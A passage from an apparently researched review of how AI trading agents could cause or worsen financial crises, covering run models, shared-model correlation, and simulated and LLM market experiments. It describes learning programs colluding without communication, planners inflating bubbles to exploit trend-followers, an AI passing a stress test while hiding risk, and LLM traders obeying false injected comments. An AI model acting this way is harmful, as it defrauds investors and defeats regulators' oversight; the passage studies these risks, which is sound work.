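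The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. In the 2024 survey, the top three accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The two cloud figures may not cover the same services, so the increase is uncertain, but firms' reliance on a few companies is well documented.

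The effect of this reliance in a crisis depends on what firms share. Two banks that rent computers from the same cloud company can run completely different trading models. If the cloud fails, both may lose their risk reports or stop quoting prices at the same time. That would remove buyers but would not by itself make anyone sell.

Sharing an LLM could make firms' decisions more alike, an effect often called monoculture, but the supplier figures don't show how alike those decisions are. In the cryptocurrency trial, moving one sentence in the prompt changed what the model focused on. Firms that share a model may therefore well act differently if their prompts differ, though they are more likely to make the same mistake when their prompts are similar. Robinhood offered free use of one OpenAI model until the end of 2026, which probably encouraged many customers to choose it.

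Financial firms have relied on risk platforms in the same way for longer. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, manages its own portfolios with a system called Aladdin and sells it to other asset managers, insurers and pension funds. Aladdin records what a client owns, estimates how much the client could lose and helps process trades. Much of this is conventional statistical modeling rather than AI.

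Many large investors see risk estimates from the same system, but it is a conjecture that they would therefore all sell together. Suppose Aladdin raises its estimate of a bond's daily volatility from 1% to 1.5%. A fund that is already at its VaR limit has to sell a third of its holding, one that uses half its limit can keep everything, and a pension fund without debts or a VaR limit might buy more. The danger depends on how many clients are close to their limits, which outsiders cannot see. The quant funds of August 2007 shared commercial risk software too, but they also had similar portfolios and a lot of borrowed money, so it is impossible to tell from their losses how much the software contributed.

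## 2022–2026: Theories of how AI traders could cause a crisis

Nobody has yet traced a market crisis to AI agents, so the argument that they could cause one relies on theory and simulation. Economists have mainly studied two possibilities. AI investors might all withdraw at once to avoid losses, or AI traders might learn to make money in ways that weaken the market.

### Run or stay

In 2022, Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and two co-authors argued that leading AI models cost so much to build that most financial institutions would end up using the same few. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2025), Danielsson and one of those co-authors, Andreas Uthemann, built a formal model of what might happen in a crisis. In the model, many investors each decide whether to withdraw their money (run) or leave it where it is (stay). The investors could be depositors at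 a bank, lenders to a hedge fund or market makers deciding whether to keep quoting prices.

The model has five quantities:

- θ is the system's financial strength, measured as the share of all the money that investors can withdraw before the system fails.
- μ is the share of the money that AI investors control.
- *p* is the probability that a human who tries to run gets out in time. AI investors always do.
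- *b* is what an investor who stays receives if the system survives. If it fails, the investor receives nothing.
- *c* is what an investor gives up by staying, or in other words what getting out is worth.

Compared with exiting, staying gains *b* − *c* if the system survives and loses *c* if it fails. A human who tries to exit but is too slow gets the same payoff as someone who stayed.

Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor sees a signal equal to θ plus a random error, and runs if the signal is low enough. The system then fails whenever its strength is below the run threshold:

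θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

The term in square brackets is the share of the money that would leave if everybody tried to run.

Danielsson and Uthemann take this formula from earlier work by József Sákovics and Jakub Steiner. An undecided investor must think that the system will survive with probability c/b, because staying is then worth (c/b) × b = c, the same as getting out. If investors have no strong prior view of θ, this probability also equals the share who try to run when θ is at the threshold θ*. Both are the chance that a signal's error is smaller than the gap between the undecided investor's signal and θ*. At the threshold, then, a share c/b of investors try to run, and the money they get out is just enough to bring the system down.

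Suppose that c/b is 0.5 and humans get out in time with probability 0.6.

| AI investors' share of the money | Share that leaves if everybody tries to run | Run threshold θ* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.50 |

A system that could lose 45% of its money would survive in the first two cases and fail in the third. The whole increase comes from speed, since AI investors in this formula are no more likely to panic than humans but always act in time. If humans used ordinary software to carry out their decisions just as fast, *p* would rise to one and the threshold would be 0.50 without any AI.

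### Sharper signals, shared information and speed

AI can also read data more accurately, which reduces the errors in investors' signals. Smaller errors don't change the threshold, but they change what happens on either side of it. The table covers the case where AI investors hold half the money, which makes the threshold 0.40, and where every error within the stated range is equally likely.

| System's strength | Share trying to run, errors up to 0.10 | Share trying to run, errors up to 0.01 |
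|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25% | None |
| 0.42 | 40% | None |
| 0.38 | 60% | Everybody |
| 0.35 | 75% | Everybody |

With the less accurate signals, 32% of the money leaves when the system's strength is 0.42. The system survives, and the authorities can see that something is wrong. With accurate signals, no money leaves at 0.42, but a slight weakening to 0.38 sets off a complete run.

The same table shows how AI can steady a market. At a strength of 0.45, a quarter of the investors with poor signals try to run from a sound system, while all those with good signals stay. Danielsson similarly argues in his 2026 teaching slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the best response to a minor shock is to absorb it or trade against it. An AI that recognizes this will stay invested and may even buy, so small shocks would do less damage than they do now.

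The example so far assumes that investors' errors are independent, so nobody can be sure what the others have seen. If many firms use the same data and the same model, their programs will make the same errors, and each can predict what the others will conclude. A run can then become self-fulfilling. Suppose again that AI investors hold half the money and the system's strength is 0.45. With independent signals, that strength is above the threshold and the system survives. But if the AI investors all expect one another to run, they withdraw 50% and the system fails, which makes running the right decision for each of them. Staying is also right if they all expect one another to stay. A false rumor could be enough to switch them from one outcome to the other. The ECB has suggested that private information could help, because it gives each investor a separate reason to run or stay.

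Speed also matters because the first to sell lose the least. Danielsson's example is the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily from several banks. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. People made those decisions over hours and days, but Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. The formula for θ* does not include the advantage of selling first, because in that model everyone who gets out in time receives the same amount.

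Programs can withdraw together without sending one another messages. When one withdraws, prices move, and others may treat the move as information and withdraw too. Danielsson adds that if the programs are still learning, each also learns from the market movements that the others have caused. They could learn from these movements either to absorb shocks together or to withdraw together.

### What could stop the run

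The model fixes the payoffs in advance and leaves out both new buyers and central banks. Each of these can matter about as much as AI does. Starting from the case in which AI investors hold all the money, it is possible to add them one at a time. (The sizes of the changes below are only illustrations.)

| Change to the all-AI example | Run threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Buyers replace withdrawals of up to 20% of the money | 0.30 |
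| Staying pays 25% more, because assets have become cheap | 0.40 |
| Leaving pays 20% more, because early sellers get better prices | 0.60 |
| Investors see a 20% chance that a rescue will repay those who stayed | 0.38 |

Buyers with 20% of the money would cancel the entire effect of replacing humans with AI. Enough such buyers appeared to end the yen sell-off of August 2024, but central banks had to supply the money in March 2020 and September 2022.

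The last row supports one of Danielsson's main worries, that official rescues could come too late because they take hours or days to organize. If AI investors expect to be ruined before help arrives, they will ignore a possible rescue and the threshold will go back up to 0.50. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want authorities to prepare lending that starts automatically, among other measures.

The model also assumes that investors choose only once, and perfectly. Programs that learn by trial and error may do worse. *Ex Machina* describes a simulated fund run in which simple learning programs withdrew too early. LLM investors came closer to the theoretical solution but coordinated less well.

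Nobody can measure θ, *b* or *c* for a real financial system, so the model can't show how likely a crisis is. It does give a good reason to think that moving money to traders who act faster makes runs more likely if nothing else changes.

### Wrong-way risk

In banking, wrong-way risk usually means that a borrower owes a bank the most just when it is least able to pay. Danielsson applies the term to trust in AI, because a firm's AI has the most authority when a crisis comes, which is when its experience is least relevant. A firm that sees its AI make thousands of good decisions about routine cash payments or small trades will reasonably give it more authority. But those decisions provide almost no evidence about how it would behave in a crisis, because crises are rare and each one is different.

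Because crises are rare, a program that was always wrong in a crisis but otherwise right would still have a nearly perfect record. A firm that has used the program for only two years may not yet have used it in a crisis.

More data would not fully solve the problem, because the course of a crisis depends on decisions that other firms and the central bank may never have faced before. Supervisors who adopt the same models as banks to keep up with them would also miss the same risks. If the supervisor's model and every bank's model then rate the system as safe, people may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

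Human experts have also seen few crises, and many of them were wrong in 2007. Danielsson argues that people are still safer as a group because they differ from one another more than AI systems do. That is plausible but not certain, since the investors who rushed to sell in March 2020 included many people making their own decisions. The argument is strongest against automatically giving an AI more authority as its record on routine tasks improves.

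### Borrowing that builds up unseen

VaR limits already allow firms to borrow more when markets are calm. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) suggests that AI could strengthen this effect in a way regulators would find hard to see.

In one theory, AI trading programs work in two stages. The first turns raw market data into a set of features, such as "prices are trending" or "trading is thin". The second combines these features into a forecast. Suppose two programs both summarize the market by its recent trend and its volatility, but one gives more weight to the trend and the other to volatility. Their forecasts would often differ, so a regulator comparing their trades would conclude that the two firms were independent. But neither program has a feature for rising margin requirements, so both will miss a wave of margin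 calls.

If many programs see the market similarly, their trades tend to push prices smoothly in one direction. The programs measure volatility as movement around a recent average, so a smooth trend hardly counts as risk, and they take larger positions. With trading costs combined into one term, the rule for each program's position is:

new position = (forecast return + κ × old position) ÷ (γσ² + κ)

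Here γ is the program's risk aversion, σ is measured volatility and κ is the cost of changing the position. With a forecast of 0.02% a day, a γ of 2 and a κ of 0.0004, the program settles at a position of 1 when volatility is 1%. If volatility falls to 0.5%, its target position rises to 4, but it moves only about a ninth of the remaining way each day and reaches 3.7 after 20 days. If volatility then jumps to 2%, γσ² outweighs κ and the program cuts its position to 1.4 in a single day. Positions therefore build up over weeks but can shrink sharply in a day. If the programs had modeled the market differently, they would have cut their positions at different times.

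Qiu and Han expect the danger to begin well before programs become identical. They have designed an experiment to test this with two groups of programs. Forecasts differ by the same amount within each group, but the programs in one group have similar features and those in the other have different ones. They predict that both groups will behave alike in calm markets, but that the group with similar features will crash harder under stress. They have not reported results yet, so this is still a hypothesis. Borrowing in calm markets and selling in volatile ones is a well-established pattern that doesn't require AI.

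### Traders that learn to collude

In all these theories, firms cause harm while protecting themselves. AI traders might also learn strategies that profit from a weaker market. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether simple learning programs would collude without being told to.

The simulated market has two AI traders who know what an asset is worth. They trade with people who buy and sell at random, and with investors who ignore news and buy whenever the price falls below its usual level. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined total of the AI traders' orders and the random orders. At the end of each period, everyone learns the asset's value, and a new asset replaces it.

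The AI traders make the most money together if they both hold back. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by $1.

| | Shares bought by A | Shares bought by B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
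| A breaks ranks | 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

Each trader would earn more in the short run by breaking ranks, which is why economists normally expect them to compete.

The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much each action is worth in each situation. Their only inputs were the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value, and they chose among 15 order sizes. At first they mostly picked sizes at random, then gradually switched to whatever had worked best. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

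When there was little random trading, the programs earned about three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned. In the example above, each program would earn $17,500, about 9% more than under competition.

#### Punishing a rival through the price

When there is little random trading, a large price rise shows that the other program has bought a lot. Both programs learned to hold back after a moderate price move and to trade aggressively after a large one. They hold back after moderate moves because the table of estimates has come to give that choice higher values, although neither program can reason about its rival.

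Dou and colleagues checked this by forcing one trained program to buy more for a single period. It earned more in that period, but in the next one both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. They reacted less strongly in the period after that, then returned to holding back. In the example, buying more gains a trader $2,250, while each period of punishment costs it $2,000. With future profits worth 5% less per period, it would take two periods of punishment to deter a trader.

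Stronger evidence comes from a second check, in which Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' inputs. The collusive profits disappeared because the programs could no longer use the price to monitor each other.

#### Giving up on aggressive trades too soon

When there was a lot of random trading, the price revealed little about the rival, and the programs did not punish each other. They still earned more than they would have under competition, but for a different reason.

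Suppose aggressive trading is really worth $10 on average and cautious trading $8. If an aggressive trade goes unusually well, a program might estimate the value of aggressive trading at $13. It then keeps trading aggressively, and the estimate comes back down towards $10. If the trade goes badly, the estimate might fall to $7. The program then switches to cautious trading and rarely tries the aggressive trade again, so the estimate stays too low. Both programs therefore end up too cautious, which happens to raise their joint profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

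#### What collusion does to a market

Under both mechanisms, the market became less liquid and prices reflected the assets' values less accurately. Most of the programs' profits came from investors who ignored news. Collusion weakened as the number of AI traders rose from four to nine, and was also weaker at intermediate levels of random trading.

None of these simulations contained a crash or a forced sale, but collusion could worsen a liquidity spiral. If forced selling pushed a share $12 below its value, two competing traders would buy 8,000 shares and bring the price back up by $8. Two colluding traders would buy 6,000 and bring it up by only $6, so the next forced seller would get a worse price than if the two had competed.

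Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the programs have no agreement or intent. This is a fair point about language and possibly about guilt, but the other investors lose the same amount of money whatever the behavior is called. The objection also reveals a legal gap, because competition authorities usually look for evidence of communication or intent.

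A firm with better software should also be able to profit from a rival that mistakenly trades too cautiously. Dou and colleagues answered in an earlier version of their paper that the rival would then upgrade too, until nobody earned much, so firms would do better to keep their basic programs. That seems to overestimate firms' restraint, since trading firms have spent heavily on small speed advantages even though rivals soon copied them.

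### Planners that exploit trend-followers

The programs in these experiments react to what has just happened. A planning program also predicts how its current actions will change the market later. In 2026, Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* described simulations of planning programs from further work with Dou and Ji. These simulations added trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and traders who would correct the price but don't have enough money to.

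Suppose a share is worth $100 and every 1,000 shares traded moves the price by $1. There is no news.

1. Two AI traders buy 2,000 shares each, which raises the price to $104. They pay $102 on average.
2. The trend-followers buy 1,000 shares for each $1 of the rise, so they buy 4,000 and the price reaches $108.
3. The AI traders sell their 4,000 shares at an average of $106, and the price falls back to $104.
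4. The trend-followers see a fall of $4 and sell their 4,000 shares, which brings the price back to $100.

The AI traders have made $16,000, which the trend-followers lost by buying at $106 on average and selling at $102. Without trend-followers, the AI traders would have bought and sold at the same average price and made nothing.

Cooperation is harder here than in the simpler market. In the third step, whichever AI trader sells first gets an average of $107, while the other gets $105, so each has an incentive to sell early. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes this as one of two obstacles, the other being that punishment is weak if no large bubble forms. The simulated planners overcame both without communicating, and when there was enough trend-following, they learned to create bubbles and then sell together. They also learned the reverse, pushing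 prices too low and then buying.

The reverse strategy is more dangerous for a liquidity spiral, because a fund that must sell when prices fall acts like a trend-follower. If a program could estimate the price at which leveraged funds would have to sell, it could sell first, push the price down to that level and buy from them cheaply. Traders have done much the same without AI, selling ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987 and apparently buying ahead of the volatility products in 2018. A planning program could search for such opportunities in many markets at once, perhaps without its owner knowing.

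### Learning to profit from stress

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Committee did not say it had observed this.

Rewarding a program only for profit could be enough to produce this behavior. Suppose a market-making program earns $1 on a calm day and $20 on a stressed one, when the gap between bid and ask is wide. Selling heavily today would cost it $2 but raise the chance of stress tomorrow from 1% to 20%. Its expected profit tomorrow would rise from $1.19 to $4.80. A program that learns the value of future situations would learn to sell, even if its instructions didn't mention market stress.

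Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Committee, had raised a similar concern in a speech in May 2024. He argued that trading programs based on neural networks might learn to amplify shocks because doing so was profitable, even if their owners did not intend this. He also thought they could make markets less resilient if many behaved alike.

The program would need to trade enough to move the market and encounter market stress often enough to learn from it. Few firms trade that much in large markets, and real stress is rare. A program could still learn the strategy in a simulator, where designers can make stress as common as they want.

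Programs might also learn to get around rules meant to limit risk. Danielsson's slides give the example of an AI that steers a portfolio through a stress test while the real risk stays the same. If a regulator tests for a 20% fall in share prices, for instance, a program could buy protection against falls of up to 20% and pay for it by selling protection against larger ones. The fund would pass the test but lose far more in a 30% fall. Bankers already do this sort of thing, but they can lose their bonuses or go to jail. Danielsson doubts that anyone knows how to give an AI a comparable reason to behave.

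Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes a more general imbalance in which AI agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. Prices would then be harder to interpret, and central banks would be at a disadvantage because AI traders could learn the banks' habits without revealing their own.

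### From simulated traders to real ones

Goldstein considers the results quite credible for real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory because they know they are in an experiment, but this doesn't affect a trading algorithm of this kind. Dou and colleagues add that their programs were deliberately simple. When they gave the programs a longer memory, collusion through prices became stronger, so more advanced software might collude more easily.

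This answers only part of the concern. The same algorithm may behave differently in a real market, because the simulated market's rules never changed and the programs could practice for as long as they needed. If each period were one trading day, even the shortest experiment would have lasted about 80,000 years. At one period per millisecond, it would have taken less than six hours, but nobody learns a real company's value every millisecond.

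Firms solve this problem by training their programs in simulators. Dou and colleagues mention the practice in support of their method, but it also weakens the comparison between their experiments and real markets. The two programs in their experiments learned against each other from the beginning, whereas real firms train their programs separately against simulated rivals. Those programs meet only when trading starts, and they may not have time to learn to cooperate. They might still cooperate if several firms bought the same trained program from one supplier.

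In the main tests, the programs also used the same algorithm and settings, and there were usually only two of them. A market for a thinly traded bond might have that few well-informed traders, but the market for S&P 500 futures has far more. Collusion is therefore most plausible in small, specialized markets where a few firms use similar software.

The experiments show that learning programs can reach harmful outcomes that nobody programmed. Dou and colleagues described their work as a qualitative proof of concept, and their figures, such as profits 10% above the competitive level, apply only to their simulated market. To find out whether the same thing happens in real markets, researchers would need to know which firms use which algorithms, and Goldstein says those data are not available.

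## 2024–2026: Experiments with markets of AI traders

The simple learning programs that colluded in simulated markets stored little more than a table of numbers. LLMs can also read news and follow written instructions, so researchers have started testing them in simulated markets. The main questions are whether LLM traders make the same mistakes at the same time, and whether this could start or worsen a crash.

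### Why more traders do not remove a shared error

A market can function with traders who make different mistakes. If one overestimates a share's value by $5 and another underestimates it by $5, their orders roughly cancel out, but if both overestimate it, they push the price up together.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each trader's action into two parts. The corrective part moves the price towards the asset's true value, as when a trader buys a share worth $120 for $100. The rest, including any response to trends or analysts' opinions, is the non-corrective part, or "error".

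Suppose *N* traders each make an error with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and the errors of any two traders have correlation ρ. The variance of their total error contains σ² once for each of the *N* traders. It also contains ρσ² once for each trader paired with each of the others, or *N*(*N* − 1) times. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

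The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not depend on *N*, so adding traders cannot bring the total below it. Ross and colleagues measured σ² as 0.021 and the second term as 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48.

| Number of traders | Variance if errors are independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
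| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1 million | Almost 0 | 0.0100 |

A million of these traders are together barely more accurate than two independent ones.

The figures come from seven LLMs' responses to 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. For each model, Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly it reacted to the gap and counted the rest of its response as error. Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability made more similar errors. Whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference, so buying models from several suppliers may do little to make their errors less similar.

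The link with ability is less certain than it looks. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The "errors" also include sensible reactions to information that all the models received. If two models both sell after a pessimistic analyst report, that counts as a shared error even if the report is right. A weak model that answers erratically will also correlate weakly with every other model, so part of the pattern may show only that better models are more consistent.

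### Sound information and false information

Ross and colleagues then simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset, whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. LLM traders, all running on the same model, traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. The price moved in proportion to net orders.

Prices followed the asset's value more closely as LLMs replaced random traders. When all the traders were LLMs, the price was off by an average of 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the highest general ability of the three but did worst because it traded more cautiously, ordering about 1.15 shares for every $1 gap between price and value, compared with 1.5 for Gemini. Traders who act alike can therefore make prices more accurate if they are right about the asset's value.

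In another test, every trader received eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling traders to use a lower estimate. If the true value rose from 100 to 120, a trader who believed the comments would estimate it at 92 to 96 and sell at 100 instead of buying. Prices became less accurate as more LLMs took part. In markets with only LLMs, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Every LLM order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did.

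This test is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary day of bad news, since real commentary is rarely unanimous for long. The comments also included instructions, so the test partly measured whether the traders obeyed them. Each condition had only three runs. Ross and colleagues did not vary the number of traders, so they did not test here whether the floor holds with more traders.

### Do LLMs follow the crowd?

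Traders can also end up on the same side by copying one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested four LLMs in an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with finance professionals in 2009. An asset starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Traders see all earlier trades, and each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A trader who ignores the signal and follows the majority is herding.

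In a second version, the asset's value often doesn't change, and only the informed traders know whether it has changed. The market maker therefore adjusts the price cautiously, so copying earlier traders can be profitable.

| | Finance professionals | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| First version: followed their own signal | 46% | 61% |
| First version: herded | 5% | 0% |
| Second version: followed their own signal | 51% | 97% |
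| Second version: herded | 6% | 0% |

(The remaining decisions include trading on only one of the two signals, trading against the crowd and not trading.)

In the second version, herding was the most profitable choice in 37% of the LLMs' decisions, but they mistakenly never herded. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and passed once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned from its bad signal alone that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and decided to sell. But each earlier purchase probably came from a trader with a good signal, which multiplies the odds of a value of 100 by about 2.3. Three more purchases than sales raise those odds to about 11.5 to 1, and the model's bad signal lowers them to about 5 to 1. The asset was therefore worth about 83, and the model should have bought it.

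When Hansen and Lee guided the LLMs to make the most profitable decisions, the LLMs herded 47% of the time and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15. Trading firms have good reason to give their software such guidance, so the finding that LLMs herd less than people is not very reassuring. Herding of this kind can improve prices if the first traders were right, but if they were wrong, everyone after them repeats the error.

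In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that LLMs can create price bubbles. They tested each of 14 models in markets where all 20 traders ran on that model, and also ran markets with 24 traders split evenly between two models. Traders could buy and sell one stock, which paid an average dividend of 0.70 per period. Cash earned 5% interest, so the stock was worth 0.70 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout. The instructions stated this value, but the price, averaged over all the models, still rose above 14 and later fell back. Results varied greatly between models.

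| Model used by all 20 traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |

(The distances are the square roots of the mean squared errors in the study.)

The traders tended to forecast that recent price rises would continue. During bubbles, they more often described the share in their written reasoning as overpriced but worth holding to sell to someone else later. Mixing two models in one market sometimes produced a smaller bubble, but some mixed markets were about as overpriced as a market with only the more bubble-prone model.

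Instructions also had a large effect in this experiment. The average price was about 17 with the ordinary instructions, about 22 when Ouyang and Sui told every trader to chase trends, and about 15 when they told traders to focus less on trends. They suggest that regulators could require stabilizing instructions. This might work for consumer products, but a firm that expected others to follow such instructions could profit by chasing trends.

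### Runs on funds and banks

Other experiments test LLMs on the choice between running and staying. In *Ex Machina*, a fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 decide whether to take their money out early. Anyone who leaves receives 1. Anyone who stays receives:

2 × strength of the fund × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

*W* is the number who leave, and the 1.25 is there because the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash. At a strength of 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if nobody leaves but only 0.92 if 20 others do. Whatever the others do, an investor should leave if the strength is below 0.50 and stay if it is above 0.77. Between those values, the right choice depends on how many others leave.

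Thirty copies of the LLM DeepSeek R1 with identical prompts made different choices in this middle range. Some reasoned that the others would stay, while others assumed the worst or treated both outcomes as equally likely. Using the same model therefore doesn't guarantee that traders will make the same decisions. Simple Q-learning programs, by contrast, all switched from leaving to staying at a strength of about 0.56. When the LLMs split, those who stayed could get less than those who left. For example, if 15 investors leave at a strength of 0.55, those who stay get only 0.98.

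Anand and his co-authors then gave each LLM investor its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. The LLMs now all followed the same kind of rule, withdrawing if their estimate was below a certain level, and the share that withdrew was close to what theory predicts. This made their behavior more predictable, but they still ran on a weak fund.

The Q-learning programs had a different weakness. In one version of the game, the fund pays 2 with a probability equal to its strength and otherwise pays nothing. This leaves the average payoff unchanged. The LLMs made the same decisions as before, but the Q-learning programs left far too often. Suppose a program correctly values staying at 1.6 in a fund with a strength of 0.8. Each time the fund pays nothing, the estimate falls by 10%, so five such results in a row bring it to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 for leaving. Such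 a streak is likely within several thousand tries. The program then rarely stays again, so the estimate remains too low, as happened with the overcautious traders in the collusion experiments.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), LLM agents played games that often ended in financial collapse. In one game, 15 depositors could withdraw from a bank in any of 12 rounds. The bank could pay everyone if they waited, but it had to sell assets at a discount to meet early withdrawals. In another, eight lenders chose whether to renew loans to a borrower whose own assets would pay out later. Each of seven LLMs played each game five times. The bank failed in 77% of its games and the borrower in 83%.

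The researchers then let the agents promise to keep their money in. The software enforced them, although two of the three kinds of promise allowed an agent to leave after giving notice.

| Remedy | Bank failures | Borrower failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% |
| The bank or borrower pays for promises | 46% | 49% |
| The bank or borrower asks for unpaid promises | 29% | 37% |
| Depositors or lenders form their own coalition | 26% | 43% |

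Paying for promises helped least because the payments added to what the bank or borrower owed, which limited how many it could offer. Promises also had to come early, because 26 of the borrower's 29 failures without a remedy happened before its first assets paid out. In the bank and borrower games with remedies, the bank or borrower survived more often when agents committed early, although agents may also have been more willing to commit when its position already looked safe.

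The failure rates are weak evidence of how often real banks would fail. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which the outcome depended on the agents' decisions, and they did not run the games with people for comparison. Their method may also have made runs more likely, because each agent reported a probability of withdrawing and the software then drew the decision at random. A depositor who reports 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds.

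The remedies would also be hard to use in a share or bond market. A bank knows its depositors and can negotiate with them, but the owners of a falling share are mostly strangers to one another.

### Shared opinions or shared selling rules

The rules that control AI traders' risk may matter more than whether the traders think alike. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI wealth managers that invest for many clients in 20 large US companies. The managers are rule-following programs, not LLMs, but the similarity of their opinions is based on the estimate by Ross and colleagues. Half the accounts sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. The first rule works much like a VaR limit, and the second resembles portfolio insurance.

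Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the managers' own trades pushed the market down 1.4% when they held 5% of the market and 2.2% when they held 15%. It made practically no difference whether one company or ten supplied the managers' models. The speed of the selling rules mattered much more. When managers held identical opinions, checking risk daily and trading at once caused a fall 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as reviewing each client once a month.

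This is because managers in the simulation mostly form opinions about which shares are better than others. A manager who prefers one share sells another to buy it, which leaves the total invested in the market about the same, whereas a volatility rule makes an account sell everything at once. Giving accounts different volatility targets and loss limits reduced the worst falls by 52%, and spreading trades over five days reduced them by 24%. Combining both measures with a cap on the managers' daily trading reduced them by 63%.

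This result partly follows from how Kohli defined opinions. LLMs that all treated the same report as a reason to leave the stock market would sell together even without a volatility rule. Consistent with this, the market in Kohli's test of false bad news fell by about 1.2% when the news reached every supplier's model, regardless of how many suppliers there were. When the news reached only one supplier's model, the market fell by about 1.1% if that supplier served 80% of clients and 0.2% if it served 10%. Using many suppliers therefore protects against a fault at one of them, but not against false news that misleads all their models.

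The size of the danger also depends on how sales move prices. In Kohli's main model, selling four times as much only doubles the fall in price, so a spiral tends to slow down. When price falls were instead proportional to sales and every account had selling rules, the worst falls grew from 3.1% to 10.5% as the managers' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%. The falls could be even larger if market makers also withdrew.

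Kohli replayed the share prices of 2020 and found that managers holding 10% of the market would have deepened that year's crash by 8.6 percentage points. But in a replay of 2008, they made the low slightly shallower, because they had sold early and started buying again before prices hit bottom. The simulation has no other investors who deliberately trade against the managers. Such investors could soften the falls or sell ahead of them.

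### Why the findings conflict

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part in both the herding experiment and the bubble experiment. They never herded in the first, but in the second, prices in their markets were typically off by 4 to 5, or roughly a third of the correct price. Since the models were the same, the difference must come mostly from the task. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a signal of known accuracy, which made it easy to calculate a value and ignore the other traders. Ouyang and Sui gave traders past prices and their own notes from earlier rounds, and rewarded them for predicting the market price, which made other traders' behavior matter more.

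The same model can also be safe in one kind of crisis and dangerous in another, a difference that a single stability score would hide. In Fu and colleagues' games, DeepSeek depositors saved the bank all five times without any remedy, but DeepSeek lenders caused the borrower to fail all five times. Claude Sonnet depositors caused the bank to fail every time, while Claude Sonnet lenders saved the borrower in three games out of five.

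Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad news, LLMs followed their signal 99% of the time. With the colors swapped, the LLMs followed it only 51% of the time, and in a quarter of cases they did the opposite of what it implied. They probably learned the colors' usual meanings from human text. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they could share habits like this one that nobody has tested for.

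Results can also go out of date quickly. Llama 3.1 70B produced the largest bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's study, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the same size, priced the share almost perfectly. This is consistent with Ross and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar errors, because the errors may also be smaller. If the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while the variance of each model's errors halves from 0.04 to 0.02, the floor falls from 0.012 to 0.010. Ross and colleagues did not show that the floor rises with ability. Better models could therefore make markets riskier or safer, depending on whether the correlation rises faster than the variance falls.

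### From herding to a full spiral

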